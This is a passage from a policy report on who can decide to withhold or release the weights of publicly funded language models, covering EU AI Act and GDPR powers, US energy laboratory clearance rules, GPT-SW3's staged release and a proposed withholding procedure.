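| GPT-SW3 40B | 40 billion | 320 billion | 7.7 × 10²² | 0.8% |

The largest GPT-SW3 model falls below the 10²³ FLOP threshold for a general-purpose model. Apertus 70B could cross the upper threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP through later training, because the guidelines count all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities. To reach it, the Swiss team would have to train the same weights on nearly nine trillion more tokens.

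The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when it falls below the training-compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII include the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input the model accepts, its benchmark results and its reach. The Act presumes a high market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but these users are hard to count when anyone can download the weights without registering. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

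Apertus 1.5 accepts images and audio, which counts slightly towards designation. But its makers have never presented it as a rival to the strongest commercial models, which have advanced a long way since 2025. Designation seems unlikely for it or any other model in the table.

### Who the provider is in a consortium

The Act's duties fall on the provider, usually the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. According to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the provider in a consortium is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the contracts and the facts. Uploading the weights to a site like Hugging Face doesn't make that site the provider.

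OpenEuroLLM's provider under the AI Act would probably be its coordinator, Charles University. If the project follows the DESCA template, the university would have to answer to the Commission for a model whose release it has no contractual power to forbid. A cautious coordinator would ask for that power in the consortium agreement. Treating the consortium as the provider instead would be awkward if the consortium isn't a legal entity, because the Commission would have nobody to fine.

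ETH Zurich and EPFL are presumably the providers of Apertus. The EU AI Act applies to them when they supply the model in the EU, even though they are in Switzerland. Providers from outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative there, but providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

A team that adapts another developer's model becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The law firm Freshfields says the Commission looks for additional training that uses more than a third of the original compute. The Polish PLLuM team collected about 150 billion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. Training a Llama model once on the whole Polish collection would add about 1% to the original compute. That is far too little to make the Polish consortium a provider, so the Commission would probably have no power over it under this part of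 the Act.

### What the Commission can order under Article 93

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request that the provider comply with its ordinary duties or, if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, take measures against that risk. It can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

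The Commission would normally start by asking for documents under Article 91. If these weren't enough, or if it wanted to investigate a systemic risk, it could evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The AI Office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. During this dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before a final measure, though the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU courts. Article 93 sets no deadline for the process as a whole.

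The text allows restriction or withdrawal "where necessary and appropriate" and doesn't expressly limit these measures to models with systemic risk. The Commission could therefore try to have a model without systemic risk, such as Lucie, withdrawn, for example if its provider refused to publish a summary of its training data. It would have to explain why a milder measure, such as a deadline for the summary, would not be enough. General fear of misuse would be a poor reason to act against such a model, because Article 53 doesn't oblige the provider to prevent misuse.

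These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus package, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. As proposed, the package did not change Article 93 or its starting date.

Timing is the main weakness of Article 93 for open models. A first-time developer arguably isn't a provider until it has put the model on the market, and by then others have copies that a recall cannot retrieve. The Commission could still require the provider to delete its download page and stop distributing updates.

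Under the EU AI Act, only providers of models above the compute threshold must notify the Commission, and they must do so within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. This may be months before release. According to Recital 112, early notice is especially important for open-source models because the rules are harder to enforce after publication. No state-funded model in the table would trigger this requirement.

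### Orders by privacy regulators

A data protection authority can intervene before a release because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as a project collects text that contains personal data, such as the names found on many web pages. Under Article 58, the authority can order the project to change how it processes the data, and it can limit the processing temporarily or ban it.

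Italy's authority has used this power against AI companies. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about a month. In January 2025 it issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both orders concerned online services that the companies ran, and DeepSeek's published weights remained available for download elsewhere.

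Whether a data protection authority can stop the publication of weights depends partly on whether the weights contain personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities coordinate, said that trained models are not always anonymous. Authorities should check case by case whether anyone could extract personal data from a model by means they are reasonably likely to use. This test is harder to pass for a model that will be public, because far more people can attack it.

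The Board also said that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order corrective measures up to erasure of the dataset or even the model. An order to erase the model before release would permanently prevent its release. However, authorities must act proportionately and would probably first require filtering, retraining or a delay. The Apertus team's measures, such as removing email addresses and reducing memorisation, would help to show that a milder order was enough.

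The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing, like the one the GPT-NL team published. If the assessment finds a high risk that the project can't reduce, the project must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to advise in writing, which it can extend by six, and can use its full powers at that stage. The risk has to concern people's personal data, so this would cover a model that exposed patients' records but not one that was good at writing malware.

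The responsible data protection authority depends on the country, as with export licences. Large companies usually deal with one lead authority for the whole EU, but a public university that relies on its public task as the legal basis for processing personal data answers to the authority of its own member state. National law may exempt public bodies from fines, but it can't remove the authority's power to issue orders. In Switzerland, the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner supervises ETH Zurich and EPFL and can order either school to suspend processing or delete personal data.

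## Whether a formal procedure for withholding exists

None of the public language model projects covered so far has a published procedure for deciding to withhold weights. Their contracts and policies contain parts of one, such as a deadline for objections or a list of permitted grounds, but no document combines them. US government laboratories come closest with the steps they follow before releasing software, although the Department of Energy designed those steps for ordinary software.

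### What would count as a procedure

A formal withholding procedure has five written parts:

- a trigger that starts a review, such as a planned upload or an alarming test result
- a named decision-maker
- criteria for the decision
- a deadline, with a rule for what happens if it passes
- a route of appeal

Without a formal procedure for withholding, Spain's digital ministry can keep the ALIA weights private by never choosing a licence, because its contract sets no deadline. If a procedure exists but doesn't name who decides, nobody is accountable for the result.

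Several mechanisms resemble a withholding procedure but serve other purposes. DESCA objections protect the partners' own interests, EU security scrutiny happens before there is a model to test, and GPT-NL's Content Board appears to be advisory. The Polish project PLLuM's published criteria for its restricted weights cover who may receive a copy under copyright law.

| Case | Trigger | Who decides | Criteria | Deadline | Appeal |
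|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US energy laboratories | Plan to release software as open source | Funding programme, then department lawyers | None listed for open-source releases | Two weeks for the programme, none for the lawyers | None |
| German ethics committees | Usually a researcher's request | Usually the researcher, after advice | Risk of serious misuse | Depends on the institution | Depends on the institution |
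| GPT-SW3 (2023) | None published | Not named | Reasons for restricting access, no test for opening it | None | None |
| Apertus (2025) | Tests before release | Not named | Comparison with existing sources, no threshold | None | None |
| ALIA partners' contract | None | Digital ministry | None | None | None specific to the licence |

The European entries are based on contracts, technical reports and announcements, not on a dedicated search for release policies, so Apertus, OpenEuroLLM or another project could have a separate policy, published or internal.

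### How US energy laboratories clear software

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run nearly all of them. At one, Argonne National Laboratory, researchers are building AuroraGPT, a series of language models for science. According to Argonne's *AuroraGPT*, each model has more parameters or more training data than the one before.

Two searches found no published account of how Argonne cleared AuroraGPT for release, and Argonne's contract with the department did not turn up either. The standard clause for laboratory contracts, *Rights in data-technology transfer* (2024), is public. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* contains a version of it, so Argonne's contract probably does too. Together with guidance from other laboratories, it suggests that a release would go through these steps:

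1. The team reports the software to the laboratory's technology transfer office.
2. Specialists check it for classified or export-controlled material.
3. The laboratory sends written notice to each department programme that paid for a substantial part of the work.
4. If a programme neither agrees nor objects within two weeks, the laboratory may claim copyright and choose an open-source licence.
5. If a programme objects, the laboratory consults Patent Counsel, the department's intellectual property lawyers, who may still approve the release.
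6. The laboratory publishes the software and sends the department a permanent link to it.

Silence counts as consent, so a programme manager who overlooks the email loses the chance to object. A programme can also give advance approval for everything it funds, and then no notice is needed.

Outside partners can have more say over a release than the department's own programmes. If a company worked on the software under a cooperative research agreement, the laboratory needs the company's authorisation for an open release unless the agreement already allows one. The two-week rule doesn't apply to the company, so the company could hold up a release by not replying.

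The open-source part of the clause lists no grounds for objecting. Under a neighbouring part, on software that a laboratory wants to sell, the department will refuse permission to claim copyright if release would harm national security, US industrial competitiveness, treaty obligations or "one or more of DOE's programs". A programme that objected to an open release would probably cite the same grounds. The last ground is broad enough to cover a chatbot that embarrassed the department.

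Patent Counsel tries to answer commercial requests within 60 days but has no deadline for open-source disputes. The clause also provides no appeal against a refusal, although it lets a laboratory appeal when the department wants to license neglected work to somebody else.

Individual laboratories add their own checks. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a classification reviewer, the directorate that funded the work, and the technology transfer and export control offices review code before release. In Berkeley Lab's biosciences division, open-source software needs approval from the laboratory's intellectual property office, the department's site office and the programme manager.

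Berkeley Lab's *Publications and software releases* describes the export check, in which a liaison in each division evaluates a publication for export-controlled information before the laboratory's own review begins. The University of California, which runs the laboratory, generally prohibits restrictions on publishing research. Only the laboratory's director or the university president's office can grant an exception, in extraordinary circumstances that don't involve censoring the results.

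These reviewers look for classified material, controlled technology and other people's code. The published steps don't include testing what a model can do, for instance whether it gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent.

### Whether the clearance rules cover weights

The open-source steps may not apply to weights. The standard clause defines a computer program as a series of instructions, rules, routines or statements that make a computer perform an operation. It treats a database, a collection of data that a computer stores and processes, as technical data instead of software. A weights file fits the description of a database better. But the definition of software also includes algorithms, formulae and related material from which someone could produce a program, and a lawyer could argue that weights fall under this part of the definition.

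The department has less say if weights are data. Under the clause, a laboratory can publish scientific and technical works without prior approval, including in online repositories. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Contract No. DE-SC0012704 Modification No. 0194* describes an earlier revision of the clause as extending this freedom to datasets. Argonne could therefore skip the two-week notice by arguing that a model on Hugging Face is a scientific work.

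The department would still have its rights as owner. By default, the government owns the data and software that a laboratory first produces under its contract, and it can demand delivery at any time. The department could publish AuroraGPT's weights itself, and presumably instruct Argonne to keep them private.

A newer order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (August 2026), requires a laboratory to give notice before publishing research that is restricted under a departmental list of sensitive topics. The laboratory must notify the programme that sponsored the research and the office that oversees the laboratory, whether the output is data or software. The order does not require approval or set a waiting period, and it binds a contractor only once the department has added it to the contract.

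The same order requires laboratories to make unrestricted results public immediately. The department's computing offices have favoured openness for longer. In *Policy Guidance*, an undated memo written after February 2002, Reed and Oliver told laboratories to release publicly distributed software as open source or through the department's software centre without restrictions. Laboratories need headquarters' approval for a restrictive licence. Reed and Oliver accept that some software should not be released at all, for example because it contains classified code, but they expect such cases to be rare. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Statement of Considerations* (2022) repeats that software funded by its scientific computing office should be open source.

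If that office funded AuroraGPT and weights count as software, Argonne would need more permission to restrict the model than to release it. It could release the model openly if the programme did not respond within two weeks, but it would need approval from headquarters to license the model only to approved researchers.

### What is known about AuroraGPT and its successor programme

At least one version of AuroraGPT appears to be available for download. A February 2025 page from Argonne National Laboratory on Hugging Face lists a seven-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The model had 26 downloads in a month, and the page still had the site's placeholder title, "Model Card for Model ID". The page describes the training settings but does not identify who approved the upload.

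Researchers can also use AuroraGPT without having its weights. TechIntelPro's *Argonne Launches AI Inference Service for Open Science* (2026) reports that the laboratory began offering it in May through a service that runs on Argonne's own computers, alongside models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Argonne could use this service to test a new version with users before deciding whether to release its weights, although nothing shows that it does.

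The U.S. Department of Energy's AI Governance Board could take on decisions about withholding weights, but the department's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) contains no procedure for them. According to the plan, the deputy secretary chairs the board, which develops rules for the department's AI research and use of AI and can resolve policy conflicts that lower groups pass up to it. The board has to meet only once a year. The department's chief AI officer can decide that a non-compliant use has to end, but this power covers only AI that the department itself uses.

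In August 2026 the department started a larger programme, the Genesis Open Models Initiative, to produce open-weight models for science. U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced the first model, Genesis-Science-1, with the US company Arcee AI. The programme's website, which Argonne hosts, describes five review stages: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026), these stages are for organisations that want to contribute data or tests. They don't cover the decision to release or withhold the model's weights.

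The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* promises that the release will include the weights. It also says that people will approve decisions about safety, security and publication. That passage describes how the model will work inside laboratory systems, where it might run a simulation and draft a report, so the approvals most likely cover those activities rather than the release of the weights. The department promised the weights before anyone could test the finished model, much as European funders do.

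### Germany's ethics committees

German universities and research institutes have ethics committees for security-relevant research, meaning work whose results others could misuse to cause serious harm. The German Research Foundation, the main public funder of university research, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, recommended such committees in 2014, after the dispute over Ron Fouchier's bird flu experiments. They also run a joint committee that supports the local ones.

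A researcher usually starts the process by asking the committee for advice, often before the work begins. The committee weighs the expected benefits against the danger of misuse. It can suggest safer methods or changes to a publication and, in extreme cases, advise against publishing.

Its opinions are generally not binding, and the researcher remains responsible for the decision. A university could write stronger powers into its own statutes, but a binding ban on publication would have to meet the Basic Law's strict conditions for restricting research.

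The committees' remit extends beyond biology and could include a model that helped people make weapons. It is not yet clear whether any of them has considered a language model. They usually work in confidence, so one could have done so without the public hearing about it.

Even advice can influence a release, because a team that published weights against its own university committee's written warning would struggle to explain that decision if someone then misused the model. The committees also show that an institution can have a standing body for questions of misuse without giving it a veto. But they depend on someone consulting them, and computer scientists may not think of a language model as security-relevant research.

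### How Sweden restricted and then opened GPT-SW3

GPT-SW3 is the clearest case of a public project that withheld its weights for safety reasons and later released them. AI Sweden first gave the model only to approved applicants, but it didn't publish who made this decision. AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 license* lists Lindholmen Science Park, the Gothenburg organisation that hosts AI Sweden, as the licensor. Lindholmen therefore had the formal power to set the terms, while the research group seems to have made the practical choices.

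The group described the restricted release as a compromise between openness and caution, and intended from the start to open the models completely. It gave access to people and organisations in Nordic language technology who wanted the models for research. Gillblad argued that only continued research on real problems could show how to reduce the risks, so applicants had to share what they learned.

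The public had already used the model by then. From October 2022 to January 2023, visitors to an art exhibition in Stockholm had more than 7,000 conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-SW3. The developers could have switched the chatbot off if it had gone wrong, but they could not do the same with the copies of the model they sent to applicants.

When Sahlgren announced the open release in November 2023, he cited feedback from approved users but didn't describe it. Outsiders can't tell whether those users found any problems, or what finding would have kept the models restricted. He also wrote that the release marked the end of GPT-SW3's development phase, so the project's timetable may also have influenced the decision. The new terms let anyone modify the models and build commercial products on them.

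Access to at least one version involved a check. In July 2026, the download page for AI Sweden's *gpt-sw3-1.3b-instruct* still included a request for users' contact details and a notice that the team processed requests once a week. This may be a leftover setting rather than a policy, and the page lists no criteria for refusing a request.

The restricted phase worked reasonably well as a trial. It gave the team almost ten months of feedback and ended in the promised open release. But it depended on the team's good faith. A different team could have kept the weights restricted for five years under the same announcement without breaking any published rule.

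### Published proposals

Researchers have suggested parts of a procedure since at least 2021. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) offers a framework for deciding whether to release a chatbot model. Under this framework, researchers would consider who might use the model, including unintended users, and consult experts and affected communities. They would also explain how people who have problems with the model can complain or appeal, and how those complaints will lead to changes. This helps the people a model affects, but it is different from an appeal against the release decision.

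*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a board to oversee staged releases, in which outside auditors get a model before the public does. Auditors who depend on the developer for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results, and a separate board would make this less likely. The same applies to a national model, because the academics best qualified to test it may also hope to join the consortium that builds the next version.

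The most detailed proposal is Kembery and Reed's *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (2024). They wrote it for large AI companies, whose access decisions they considered ad hoc and opaque. For example, Meta's chief executive had said the company would not open-source a model if a change in its abilities made that irresponsible, but at the time Meta had not explained how it would decide.

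Kembery and Reed recommend that a developer fill in a grid before each release. The columns are ways of using the model: a chat window, a programming interface, a fine-tuning service, and downloadable weights. The rows are groups of users, from governments and trusted auditors to researchers and the general public. For each combination, the developer tests what the model can do, estimates how skilled and well-resourced the users are, and records whether the evidence supports access.

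The grid makes it harder to treat release as a yes-or-no question. A university might find good evidence that the public can safely use its model through a chat window, but need more tests before it offers the weights. Kembery and Reed suggest a sustained period of monitored access when the evidence is unclear. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a developer can limit or block users of a hosted service but can't monitor people who run the model themselves. However, small public projects may not have the budget to run a hosted service for months.

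The proposal also calls for advance commitments, including one not to offer any form of access without a clear safety case (a documented argument that it is safe enough). It says the developer should name who is accountable for the decision and record what would have to change for it to decide differently. This covers three parts of the test, which are criteria, a decision-maker and, in effect, a trigger. Kembery and Reed don't set a deadline or a route of appeal. A company can manage without these because it usually owns the model outright, but a public project has partners, funders and users who were promised the weights, and they need to know when they will get an answer and how to contest it.

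### A possible procedure for a public project

A university or consortium could fill these gaps with a fairly short document. The periods below are only illustrative.

| Part | What the document could specify |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Every planned upload of new weights, and any serious safety finding before an upload |
| Decision-maker | A named official screens the model; a panel with a majority from outside the project decides on flagged models |
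| Criteria | Added danger compared with models already available, leaks of personal or confidential data, and an absolute limit for the worst abilities |
| Deadline | 14 days for screening; 30 days for the panel, with one extension of 30 days for more tests |
| Appeal | A different body decides within 14 days, and nobody uploads the weights in the meantime |

If a model raised no concern, the procedure would delay its release by at most two weeks. The longest case would take 14 + 30 + 30 + 14 = 88 days. In a consortium that already requires 45 days' notice of publications, the screening could run during the notice period and add no delay.

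The hardest choice is what to do when a deadline passes without a decision. The US energy laboratories treat silence from a funder as consent, while the European Commission treats its own silence on a grant amendment as a refusal. An official can block a model by doing nothing if silence means refusal, but a dangerous model could go online because a panel member was ill if silence means consent. One solution is to release a model if the first screening passes its deadline without a decision, but to send a flagged model straight to the appeal body if the panel misses its deadline.

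The outside majority on the panel matters because the people who built a model want to publish it. The two leads of Apertus, for example, also sit on the programme's steering committee. In Germany, a university could use its existing ethics committee as the panel if it added people who know how to test language models.

A decision to withhold should also expire. Kembery and colleagues recommend that developers publish criteria for both widening and refusing access. If the panel had to reconsider every six months, it would eventually have to release a model once newer public models had surpassed it, or give a new reason for keeping it private.

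Finally, the document has to cover who can use the upload account. In 2024, Microsoft's release process required a toxicity test, but the WizardLM-2 team published its weights without one. A project could require two people to approve any change that makes weights public, one of them from outside the research team.

### The case for having one

An open release is permanent, so whoever decides on it on the public's behalf should be identifiable. If something went wrong with Apertus or GPT-SW3, a parliament could not find out from the published documents who approved the release. Universities already expect a named committee to approve a medical trial involving a few dozen people, so it is odd to require less for a file available to everyone in the world.

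A procedure also protects researchers who find something worrying. Without one, a doctoral student with a bad test result has to persuade professors who have promised the weights to a ministry. Under a written rule, such a result would automatically trigger a review.

Users benefit too. Kembery and Reed argue that businesses and governments need to know what access they can expect. A hospital planning to build on a national model can't plan around an open-ended delay the way it could around a decision date.

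A formal procedure does not guarantee a good decision. Kembery and Reed themselves warn that a badly implemented policy could reduce the demand for legislation without making access any safer. A panel that approved every model with little review would give the public false confidence, so any panel should at least publish its reasons and the tests it relied on.

### Interference, delay and weak models

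The first objection is political: a formal power to withhold gives a minister one official to pressure, which is easier than controlling a scattered group of researchers. The minister's concern might have little to do with safety. Academia Sinica in Taiwan took down a model in 2023 after it described itself as Chinese, and a government could easily want to keep a model private because of its answers about a war or an election.

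Ministers can already press projects to withhold weights through budgets and appointments, and they can do it by phone without leaving a record. A formal procedure could make this interference more visible by requiring written reasons and excluding political embarrassment as a ground for withholding. How well this works depends on the independence of the panel that decides. If the ministry appoints the members, the procedure would make the ministry's preferences look respectable. A government with little respect for universities would probably do more harm with such a panel than without one.

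Delay does less harm if the deadlines are short, but it still does some. Kembery and colleagues note that limits on fine-tuning may particularly hurt people who use languages with little training data, and those are often the people a national model is for. Researchers also need access to study safety. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* adds that the few teams able to build large models can't imagine every useful application or every test that might reveal a flaw. A project that keeps its weights private may therefore miss problems that outsiders would have found.

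The strongest objection to a panel is that it would spend its time approving harmless models, since most publicly funded models are weaker than ones anyone can already download. In Keller's comparison, GPT-NL did worse than an older and much smaller Apertus model on all four Dutch tests. Withholding such a model would hardly inconvenience a criminal, who could use a better one, but Dutch schools and companies would lose something built for them.

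That is largely right about general abilities, which is a good reason to keep the first screening quick. A project could also copy the energy laboratories' use of blanket approvals and exempt models below a certain size that use only public data. But somebody still has to make the comparison, and two kinds of model can fail it even if their general abilities are unimpressive.

Releasing a model's weights can cause harm even when stronger public models exist, if the model is specialised or has memorised private text. AuroraGPT's makers want it to help with scientific work, so a future version could outperform larger public models in a narrow area such as nuclear materials, while remaining worse at nearly everything else. If a model recites a patient's records or a supplier's confidential manuals, a stronger public model doesn't reduce the harm, because the stronger model doesn't contain that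 text.

A light procedure seems worth having even for projects that will almost never use it. Screening would take a small team a few days per model. An elaborate procedure, with months of review for every eight-billion-parameter model, would take more effort than the risk justifies and would give ministries and commercial partners more opportunities to interfere.
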